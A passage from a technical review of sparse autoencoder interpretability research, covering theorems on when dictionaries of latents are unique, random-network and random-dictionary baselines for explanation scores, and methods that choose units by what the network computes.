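Suppose an input contains blue at strength 2 and square at strength 1, in perpendicular directions. The compound latent for blue squares mixes the two equally, so it leaves a squared error of 0.5. The other eight compounds can't remove this error, because each of them adds as much colour as shape. An analyst could add a tenth latent with twice as much blue as square, but if the two strengths vary independently, no finite number of such latents covers every proportion. Only the dictionary with separate colours and shapes describes all the inputs. (K-richness also demands inputs with two colours or two shapes, but the argument about blue squares doesn't need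 them.)

If each colour and shape is either on or off, all blue squares are the same point. The nine compounds then describe each input exactly, using one active latent. The strengths are not K-rich, so the theorem doesn't apply.

A fact about the network determines which of the two dictionaries fits, and an analyst could in principle measure it. Real strengths may fall between these extremes. If they vary by only a few per cent, the compounds leave a tiny error, and an SAE that tolerates some error gains little by using the six separate latents instead.

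### Broad and narrow atoms

K-richness also fails when a narrow property occurs only alongside a broad one, as labradors do with dogs. Let the dog atom d have strength s and the labrador atom l have strength t. For any λ ≥ 0, the same vector can be written in another way:

s·d + t·l = (s + λt)·d + t·(l − λd)

The new dog latent is still active whenever s is positive, and the new labrador latent whenever t is. Only the labrador latent's direction and how strongly the dog latent activates have changed. If d and l are perpendicular and λ is 1.1, the old and new labrador directions have a cosine similarity of 0.67, just below the usual cutoff. Two runs could therefore learn labrador latents that are active on exactly the same texts, but an analyst who compared directions would call them unshared. For such hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove only that SAEs recover which inputs each atom is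 active on, not its direction.

A negative λ would produce absorption. If both strengths are always 1, setting λ to −1 makes the dog latent inactive on every labrador text. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a labrador text can have more "labrador" than "dog", in which case the dog latent would need a negative activation. This argument also requires the strengths to vary independently.

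### What a dictionary that is too small should find

An SAE probably has fewer latents than the network has atoms, so the uniqueness theorem alone predicts nothing about it. Peng and colleagues add a second theorem, the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers atom i whenever

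pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C depends on neither m nor M. Larger dictionaries should thus recover more and more of the most common atoms. The theorem assumes that the analyst allows K active latents, that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, that each atom sometimes occurs without each other atom, and that the strengths are well spread out.

The guarantee is weak. If the share of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows with the square root of the number of latents. For 4,096 latents, that is 64 times an unknown constant. In the team's simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

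If only one sparse decomposition fits, many latents in a small SAE should recur in every larger one. Two SAEs trained on different texts should also share the latents for atoms that are common in both texts. And a large enough SAE should have latents for both the broad and the narrow members of a hierarchy, even if the broad latents vanish at intermediate sizes.

They explain the last prediction with three atoms, for pets, cats and dogs, where every text about a pet is about a cat or a dog. Given one latent for this family, an SAE learns a mixture of all three atoms that is active on every pet text. Given two, it learns pet-plus-cat and pet-plus-dog, and neither is active on every pet text. Given three, it can learn the atoms separately, so one latent is again active on every pet text. If only one latent may be active at a time, though, the two compounds remain the best choice, so a tight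 sparsity limit has the same effect as a small dictionary.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so a computer can compare texts by comparing their vectors. The team trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million such vectors, repeatedly doubling the size from 512 latents to 131,072 and raising k with it from 32 to 128. The table uses one-to-one matching of decoder directions at a similarity of at least 0.7.

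| Latents | k | Gemini: recur in every larger dictionary | Nemotron: recur in every larger dictionary | Gemini: shared with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents at size 4,096 have a counterpart in each of five larger dictionaries when matched by direction. Matching by activation instead gives 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. The share also depends somewhat on sparsity. When the team retrained the size-4,096 dictionaries with k = 128, 59% and 64% of their directions recurred.

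The seed column shows the same decline with size that Paulo and Belrose saw in language models. The theory explains this decline by a growing core of common atoms and a long tail of rarer ones that a run may miss. The number of shared latents does grow, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Recurring latents also tend to be more common. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen recurring latent is active more often than a non-recurring one 80% to 92% of the time.

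This is good evidence that changing a dictionary's size doesn't change all of its latents, but weaker evidence for atoms. Because C is unknown, the theory is as compatible with a share of 20% as with 70%, and only a share near zero would clearly have counted against it. Leask and colleagues had also moved many latents between dictionaries of different sizes, but drew the opposite conclusion.

For the second prediction, the team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one drawn from datasets built on Wikipedia and one from the remaining datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across collections. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%. SAE directions evidently depend less on the choice of texts than PCA directions do. The SAE match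 rates may understate how little the directions depend on the texts, because some directions would fail to match even between two SAEs trained on the same texts from different seeds. But one of the five collections contains all the others, so some pairs of SAEs saw many of the same texts, which could have raised the match rates.

### Broad latents that come back

The third test used three hierarchies of properties with known answers: the first one or two letters of a word, the country and continent of a city, and the biological classification of a species. For each property, the team picked the latent that best detected it on half the examples and scored that latent on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, average accuracy was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

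Words beginning with "a" show the dip and return. The table gives the share of words on which Gemini's broad "a" latent is active.

| Latents | k | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of these words in place of a broad latent. The largest dictionary also has narrow latents, but its broad latent covers the words too. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of a broad and a narrow latent in this dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns, so a large dictionary can contain broad latents as well as narrow ones.

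But k rose along with the size. When the team also gave the smaller dictionaries k = 128, the dip disappeared. The "a" latent could therefore have returned because of the looser limit on active latents rather than the extra latents. Peng and colleagues suggest that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about a low L0. An analyst who sees a broad latent disappear should therefore try a higher k before concluding anything about the network.

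Peng and colleagues treat latents in small dictionaries as mixtures of atoms that only large dictionaries separate. In a dictionary of size 4,096, one Gemini latent responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. At size 131,072, each of the three has its own latent. Their theory reverses Leask and colleagues' view that latents in large dictionaries are often mixtures of simpler latents in small ones.

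Either kind of latent can be written as a sum of the other kind, so such examples don't show which are the parts. A better test is whether related latents in a large dictionary still share a common component. Among Gemini's latents for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at dictionary size 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. That favours the atomic account, but it covers one family of latents in one model, and k doubled between the two sizes.

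### Why endless splitting remains possible

Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary of unlimited width has one latent for every ray of data appears to conflict with this because he uses a different objective. His dictionaries minimise total activation, which falls when the text about both cats and cars gets its own latent. The atomic theory limits the number of active latents, whatever their total activation. If the limit allows two, giving that text its own latent has no advantage.

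Peng and colleagues also compare only dictionaries that meet the isometry condition. For K of 2 or more, this excludes any dictionary with latents for cat, car and an exact mixture of the two, because the three are linearly dependent. It also excludes the nearly parallel latents that an index of similar texts would need. Neither an L1 penalty nor ordinary TopK training enforces the condition, so a real SAE can learn a dictionary that the theorems don't cover.

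Even without these restrictions, the uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out an index of the training texts. A finite set of texts is never K-rich when K is 2 or more, because one line through each point covers them all. The theorem therefore applies to an idealized range of possible inputs. It also doesn't apply to alternative decompositions that have more than M latents and use K or more of them at a time.

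Uniqueness thus depends on the standard for comparing dictionaries. If an analyst wants few active latents, a small dictionary and latents that stay distinct, the network may determine which dictionary is best. If the analyst instead minimises total activation without limiting the dictionary's size, a different dictionary can be best for the same network.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The postulate is a precise form of a view that Lewis Smith had criticised in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He uses "feature" to mean a direction with a specific function in the model, and takes the strong feature hypothesis to imply that any mechanism in a network can usefully be broken down into features.

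Like Barez and colleagues, Smith considers the weak linear representation hypothesis well supported. He calls the strong version "much more speculative" and argues that finding many linear representations does little to confirm it. He also points out that linearity and interpretability could each hold without the other. A network's parts could all be interpretable but stored in a more complicated format than directions, or they could be directions that are very hard to understand.

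Peng and colleagues answer one argument against the strong view. The recovery principle shows that a true dictionary can exist even when SAEs disagree across seeds, sizes and training texts, a disagreement critics could cite as evidence against one. The principle also turns a vague hypothesis into predictions that could have failed.

Smith's main objection still stands, because recurring latents only add examples of linear representations. In the Gemini dictionary with 32,768 latents, about half did not recur in the larger dictionaries. Under the theory, these could be mixtures or rare atoms that other runs missed. But they would look much the same if part of each activation vector were not built from atoms, and the tests don't distinguish these cases.

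The tests also provide little evidence about mechanisms. They use the final vectors of embedding models, so there are no later layers in which to examine how the atoms are used. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step. A unique dictionary is also not necessarily interpretable, because the theorems do not involve descriptions.

Curved features are another difficulty. A complete circle of activation vectors centred on the origin can't satisfy the postulate. Opposite points sum to zero, so adding their codes gives a nonzero code with at most 2K active latents that reconstructs to zero, which the isometry condition forbids. Peng and colleagues reply that curves can arise from ordinary atoms whose strengths rise and fall together. They picked twelve month-related latents from the largest Gemini dictionary and recovered the curved arrangement of the 366 calendar dates from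 their activations alone. But an SAE that covers a curve with overlapping latents would also preserve its shape, so this result doesn't show that the network itself builds the curve from twelve atoms.

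## High scores from random networks and random dictionaries

The uniqueness theorems assume that a network has a true dictionary. Researchers can test how much a high score proves without that assumption by running the same scoring procedure on a random network or a random dictionary, which training never shaped. If the score stays high, learned features aren't needed to explain it.

In terms of s(N, D, J), an analyst can replace the trained network N with one whose weights are random, train an SAE on it with the same settings, and use the same judge. If the two networks score equally well, the score reflects the text and the method rather than what the network learned. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the trained network and fix part of the dictionary D at random values. If that dictionary scores as well as an ordinary one, a high score doesn't show that training found the right directions.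 (The random rotation of conv5 was a similar control, and there the score fell sharply.)

### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested random networks using five versions of each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 latents per dimension, k = 32 and 100 million tokens of text.

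| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Re-randomized | All weights, drawn again with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | The same, but the model keeps its trained token vectors |
| Noise control | The input only: each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, and the weights are the trained ones |

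For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen latents. In the fuzzing test, the model then judged whether marked tokens fit an explanation. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

At every model size, the trained and random versions scored similarly, well above the noise control, which stayed near 0.5. Detection scores followed the same pattern. The noise control's low scores also suggest that the judge wasn't inferring the answer from the marks alone, a flaw Chen found in another collection of fuzzing tests.

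Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models, and it was often far lower for the noise control. Heap and colleagues couldn't usefully compare how well the models predict text from the reconstructions, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

These results held with 16 to 128 latents per dimension on Pythia-160M, and with a billion training tokens on two of the models. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and k = 4 had clearly worse reconstruction, but their explanation scores hardly changed.

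Scores rose with model size in both trained and random models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the SAEs had more latents in larger models, so each latent could be more specific and easier to describe. An analyst who had tested only trained models might have concluded that larger networks learn clearer features.

### How a random network passes on sparse structure

A random transformer has learned nothing, but it still processes text, and a given token enters it as the same vector every time. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions plus a little noise:

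x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the directions and z is the sparse code. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The code z is unchanged, but the directions differ. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore find much the same latents as one trained on x. If "record" has its own direction in the input, it usually has one after the random layer too, and the description "the word record" predicts when that latent is active. One latent in layer 16 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with random weights and trained embeddings, responded to this word and scored 0.969. The noise control breaks the link between a token and its vector, so its latents score no better than chance.

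Real transformers also apply nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU layer. The data contained 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. SAEs could encode these inputs much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. This difference nearly disappeared after both passed through the network, because its outputs were fairly sparse even when its input was noise. A random network may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

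### Latents that only training produces

Bricken and colleagues had already run a random-weights control on their one-layer model in 2023. An online discussion of Heap and colleagues' results, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, quotes their findings. Many latents responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of LaTeX or program code, and the team couldn't find sensible descriptions of them. One participant in the discussion argued that single-token latents are the easiest kind for a language model to explain, which would account for the similar averages.

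Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, across the examples that activate it most. The entropy is zero for a latent that responds to only one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random models.

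High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. Entropy is more informative when combined with the explanation score. In the random versions of the largest model, latents spread over many tokens tended to have poor scores. The trained version also had latents with both high entropy and a high score. One in layer 20, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90, responded to parts of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie.

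Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary and don't claim that it captures abstractness directly. For instance, it can't detect sensitivity to context. A latent that is active on "record" only in text about athletics would have an entropy of zero, even though the network must use the surrounding words to activate it. Heap and colleagues conclude that average explanation scores are poor evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

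*SAEBench* reports an independent comparison of the trained and random (Step 0) versions of Pythia-1B, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10. The trained model's detection scores were only slightly higher. It did much better at predicting labelled properties of text from single latents, and on a test that removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. On most of these tests, the random model's latents were no more useful than its raw activations.

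### Freezing parts of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized the SAE. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above (within about 37 degrees).
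- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds each. Each SAE has 73,728 latents, of which an average of 160 are active. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single latent predicts a labelled property.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
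|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The explanation scores come from detection with 50 active and 50 random passages per latent. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

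Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so passing the standard tests doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. "Match" somewhat overstates the result, because in their significance tests across models, layers and designs, the trained SAE was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Still, many of the gaps are small, and a purely random dictionary ought to do much worse on probing if the test required learned directions. They suggest that selection partly explains the baselines' scores, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any property by chance.

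The causal editing test replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. The score averages the edit's success at changing the intended property and at leaving others unchanged. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than no edit. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline that had no effect would score almost as well. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485.

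### Which part of the SAE stays random

An explanation score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE's score of 0.88 shows that a latent can be active on a clear topic while its decoder direction stays close to a random one. It doesn't show that random units are interpretable, because freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn. An analyst who wants to use the decoder direction, for example to add a concept to the network's activations, can't rely on the explanation score to show that the direction is right. Freezing the encoder randomizes when latents are active, and explanation scores were much lower in that case.

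The soft-frozen directions also have more freedom than the name suggests. If r is a latent's starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, the latent may move to

0.8r + 0.6u

The latent then has a similarity of 0.6 with u. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction, but a latent can contain a good part of a feature without coming that close to it. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity with u from 0.6 to 0.31, yet probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Good scores on these two tests therefore seem to require little movement from the starting directions.

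The random directions in the table's frozen decoder come from a distribution modeled on how the real activations vary, so they already contain some information about the network. When the directions are drawn uniformly instead, explained variance drops from 0.57 to 0.43.

An observation about ordinary training led to the soft-frozen test. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still near their starting points.

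### Subtracting the random network's score

A random network can serve as a baseline in the way that a placebo does in a drug trial. Let D(N) be the dictionary that a fixed training recipe learns from the network N, and let N₀ be the random network. The network's share of the score is then

share = s(N, D(N), J) − s(N₀, D(N₀), J)

Both sides of the comparison must use the same recipe and the same judge. Heap and colleagues published individual fuzzing scores for a few randomly chosen latents of Pythia-6.9B, which are enough for an example. The averages here cover ten latents per version, two from each of layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16.

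| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | 0.83 |
| Noise control | 0.51 |

Without a baseline, an analyst would compare 0.92 with the guessing level of 0.5 and credit the network with 0.42. Subtracting the random network's score instead leaves 0.92 − 0.83 = 0.09. With so few latents, the standard error of this difference is about 0.05, so the example shows the method rather than giving a reliable estimate for Pythia.

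The result also depends on what the analyst randomizes. This baseline keeps the trained embeddings, so anything the network learned about individual tokens counts towards the random score. The 0.09 reflects only the contribution of the other weights. Step 0 would give a different baseline, because its weights differ in size from the trained ones. In Heap and colleagues' tests, the re-randomized models resembled the trained ones more closely than Step 0 did.

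The choice of test can even change which model scores higher. In the *SAEBench* comparison, classifiers trained on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one, a difference of 10 points. The difference on detection was small. The random model scored higher on a test of whether removing the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes unharmed. This doesn't mean training made the features worse, because the test measures changes in accuracy within one model, and the random model's classifiers start from a lower accuracy. Even the 10-point difference can look small or large, depending on the comparison. It is less than a quarter of the trained model's lead over guessing, but it also means that the trained model's classifiers made over 60% fewer errors than the random model's.

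Some scores need a different baseline, which keeps the network and its units but uses wrong descriptions. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of clinical trials, compared SAE latents with neurons and random directions. One of its scores tested each unit on passages written to fit the unit's name, and it did not distinguish the three kinds of unit. When the passages were written for another unit's name, neurons and random directions still scored 36% to 66%, because they are active on almost any text, while SAE latents scored only 2% to 4%. The scores of SAE latents therefore depended much more on having the right name, which the first test did not show.

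Subtracting average scores can also hide a change in the kinds of latents a network has. Suppose every latent in a random network responds to a single token and scores 0.90. In the trained network, half the latents respond to single tokens and score 0.95, and the other half respond to abstract topics and score 0.85. Both networks average 0.90, so the trained network's share is zero, although half its latents have no counterpart in the random one. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing latents of similar entropy. Among the Pythia latents in the example, the three from the trained model with entropy above 0.3 average 0.89, and the two from the random model average 0.64, a difference of 0.25 instead of 0.09. Five latents are too few to establish the size of the gap, but its direction agrees with what Heap and colleagues saw across all the latents they sampled from that model.

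## Choosing units by what the network computes

Explanation scores measure how well an explanation predicts when a unit is active, and random networks can score well. More strictly, an analyst could require units to explain how the network produces its output. If two dictionaries reconstruct a layer equally well but only one matches the steps that later layers carry out, this requirement would favour that one and leave the analyst fewer choices.

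### Training on the output

An ordinary SAE has to rebuild everything that varies in a layer, even the parts that later layers ignore. Braun and colleagues designed their end-to-end SAEs to avoid this. They put the reconstruction back into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones y. The model's weights stay fixed, and the SAE learns by minimising

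KL(ŷ, y) + φ × (sum of the latent activations)

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The analyst sets φ, the weight of the sparsity penalty. This loss does not require the SAE to reconstruct the layer's activations. A third version adds a penalty on errors in the activations of later layers. The table compares SAEs on GPT-2 small that worsen its predictions by similar amounts.

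| What the SAE has to preserve | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed 60% fewer active latents than the ordinary one, so many of the ordinary SAE's latents contribute little to GPT-2's predictions. The end-to-end SAE's explanation scores were no worse, but it took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

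In the toy layer, this loss can leave both the reconstruction and the choice of latents open. Suppose later layers depend only on the component along the cat direction, (0.6, 0.8). That component is 5 for both the cat text, (3, 4), and the text about cats and cars, (7, 1), so an end-to-end SAE could replace the first vector with the second without changing the output. If later layers use the whole plane, (7, 1) has two exact codes, one on the topic latents and one on the neuron latents. Both preserve the output, so only the sparsity penalty can distinguish them.

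In GPT-2, the SAEs trained only on the output produced activations in later layers that were very different from the original model's. Braun and colleagues worried that such an SAE might use a later computation that the model normally uses for something else or doesn't use at all. They added the penalty on later activations to discourage this. The penalty also made the directions more stable across seeds.

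Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a related problem when they replaced all four MLP layers of a small language model with transcoders trained on the model's output. Some transcoders were trained on the model's original activations. The best of these raised the prediction loss by only 0.18 when they received the original activations, but transcoders trained this way raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. Other transcoders were trained on activations containing those errors, and they failed when they received the original activations. They had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original layers don't do.

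### Reading a latent's effect from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the model's weights to judge the latents of an existing SAE. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, which shows the tokens the latent promotes. They also multiply its encoder direction by the model's token vectors, which shows the tokens that tend to activate it. Neither step requires input text or a language model judge.

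A latent passes the test if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if a few tokens dominate its scores. For example, one latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes words such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". When latents were judged by the tokens they promote, an average of 24% passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B.

These shares depend on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass. But the ranking of layers by pass rate hardly changed when they moved the cutoffs between the 25th and 75th percentiles (a rank correlation of at least 0.95). In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early latents pass when judged by the tokens they promote, but many pass when judged by the tokens that activate them, and this pattern reverses in late layers.

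Liu and Deng then switched off 100 passing latents per layer and measured the change in the score of each latent's top token. The median change per layer ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for latents that were active at the same position but had failed the test. Part of this gap comes from the selection, because a latent passes only if its direction points clearly towards a few tokens. A latent that fails may still matter, for instance by changing which earlier words the next layer attends to.

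The weights can therefore show what a latent does, but Liu and Deng don't use them to choose the dictionary. A second SAE could have different latents that pass the same test equally well.

### Splitting the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that divides the network's weights into components instead of dividing its activations. Each component was as large as the whole network, and the analyst had to decide in advance how many could be active on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both limitations. They write a weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, so that

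Wx ≈ Σ (v · x) u

Each piece reads the input x along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

For every input, a small trained network predicts each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and runs the original network with the altered weights. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. Training penalises changes in the original network's output, the total importance of the pieces, and any difference between W and the sum of the pieces.

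Suppose a matrix copies the cat-and-car plane. One piece can copy the cat direction and another the car direction. On the cat text (3, 4), the car piece outputs zero, so the method can remove it. If the pieces were instead split along the two neurons, this text would need both. The penalty on importance therefore favours splitting by topic if most texts mention only one topic.

Suppose a third piece copies the direction of (7, 1). It can handle the text about both topics by itself, which is why an L1 penalty would give that text its own latent in an SAE. The cat and car pieces would then count as unimportant on this text, so the output would have to stay the same whether they were on or off. But with all three on, the output is (14, 2) instead of (7, 1). The three pieces also no longer add up to the matrix. The method therefore gives the analyst no reason to keep adding narrower pieces.

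Tests on toy networks support this argument. One used the network that stores five properties as a pentagon in two numbers. Given 20 pieces, the method used five, one for each property, and shrank the others to almost nothing. The directions of those five matched the true ones with a cosine similarity of 1.000. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted a matrix that copies the two numbers, and the method found two more pieces for it. Almost every input needs both of these pieces, and any two independent directions in the plane would work, so the unit is the plane, as with the circle of days.

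In a harder test, a network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The new method split the network's input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function, each spread over several neurons. It split the output matrix into 50 pieces that act together as a single component. The older method had split the output matrix into about 100 components, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to the number of active components the analyst had set. But the new method also splits the output matrix into roughly one piece per function if the penalty on importance is too high. The output becomes less accurate at that setting, so an analyst has some warning, but in this test the researchers also had a good idea of the right answer for the input matrix.

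### A small language model

The 2026 version of the method decomposes a whole, very small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the combination of removals that does the most damage, because random removals may miss it. They also added a penalty on pieces that are important too often, because otherwise one piece can do two unrelated jobs.

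The decomposition could use up to 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 were in use after training. The model needs an average of 205 of them per token. With only the important pieces switched on, the prediction loss is 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the decomposition leaves out much of what the model learned later.

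Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available. By a stricter count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, while the number of live latents in transcoders rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. Leask and colleagues looked for this kind of stability in SAEs and did not find it.

The number of pieces can be stable even if the pieces themselves differ between runs. The table shows the average similarity between each direction and its nearest counterpart in a run with a different seed.

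| Method | Trained to preserve | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | Each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoders | The model's output | 0.44 |
| Weight pieces, reading directions | The model's output | 0.52 |
| Weight pieces, writing directions | The model's output | 0.48 |

Untrained pieces score about 0.13, so the runs have something in common, but much less than runs of ordinary transcoders do. The low similarity also weakens another argument that the pieces don't split. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one counterpart in the largest, compared with 57% of the latents in a small transcoder. But a counterpart had to have a similarity above 0.5, and many pieces may have had none.

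Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness to its computation matters more than agreement between seeds. If they are right, requiring a decomposition to explain the computation rules out many candidates but leaves more than one.

### Stable effects from unstable latents

The effects of latents may agree across runs even if the latents themselves don't. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report something like this for networks that learn to solve physics equations, such as the one for heat flow. They trained three networks for each of six equations and three SAEs for each network. After one-to-one matching, the latents of two SAEs on the same network had an average similarity of only 0.35, and about 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7.

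They also removed the latent that best tracked a physical quantity, such as the temperature gradient, and measured what fraction of the equation's space and time was needed to cover 80% of the resulting change in the output. For heat flow, the fraction was 17%, compared with 70% when they removed a PCA direction. They report that this fraction varied by less than 0.05 across network seeds for four of the six equations. They conclude that localised effects belong to the network rather than to any particular SAE.

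The experiment doesn't establish this. Patil and colleagues measured localisation with only one SAE per network, so they didn't test whether it survives a change of SAE seed. The results they cite to show that the variation is small list spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, although these may include differences between physical quantities. Their comparison with other latents is also inconsistent, because they count four of the six equations as successes even though, by their own definition, the chosen latents had less concentrated effects than the control latents on those equations.

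The sparsity penalty may explain the result. They removed latents from the last hidden layer, which the network turns into its output by a fixed linear step. The change at each point is therefore

change in output = latent's activation × a constant

An SAE latent affects the output only where it is active, and the sparsity penalty limits its activity in space and time. PCA has no such penalty, and its directions are active almost everywhere. Another SAE with the same penalty would probably have localised effects too, so the stability of these effects is weak evidence about the network.

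### When the map does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) makes the main objection to choosing units by causal tests. To show that a network follows an algorithm, researchers define a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. For example, the algorithm might first determine whether a text mentions cats, then use the answer to choose the next word. Researchers use the map to edit the activations so that "mentions cats" changes from true to false, then check whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm.

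With a linear map, this change moves the activation vector along one direction. If every text has its own activation vector, an unrestricted map can identify the text from its vector and compute the algorithm's variables itself. It can then change a variable by replacing the activation vector with any vector that produces the required output. The test then succeeds even though the network never carried out the algorithm's steps.

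Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, such maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task that the models couldn't do. Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set a limit on the maps' complexity between linear and unrestricted.

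Linear maps are arguably a reasonable choice because many concepts seem to have linear representations. The result then depends on an assumption about the network that other experiments can support or undermine. A random network can serve as a baseline here too. If the maps fit it as well as they fit the trained network, the fit gives no evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.

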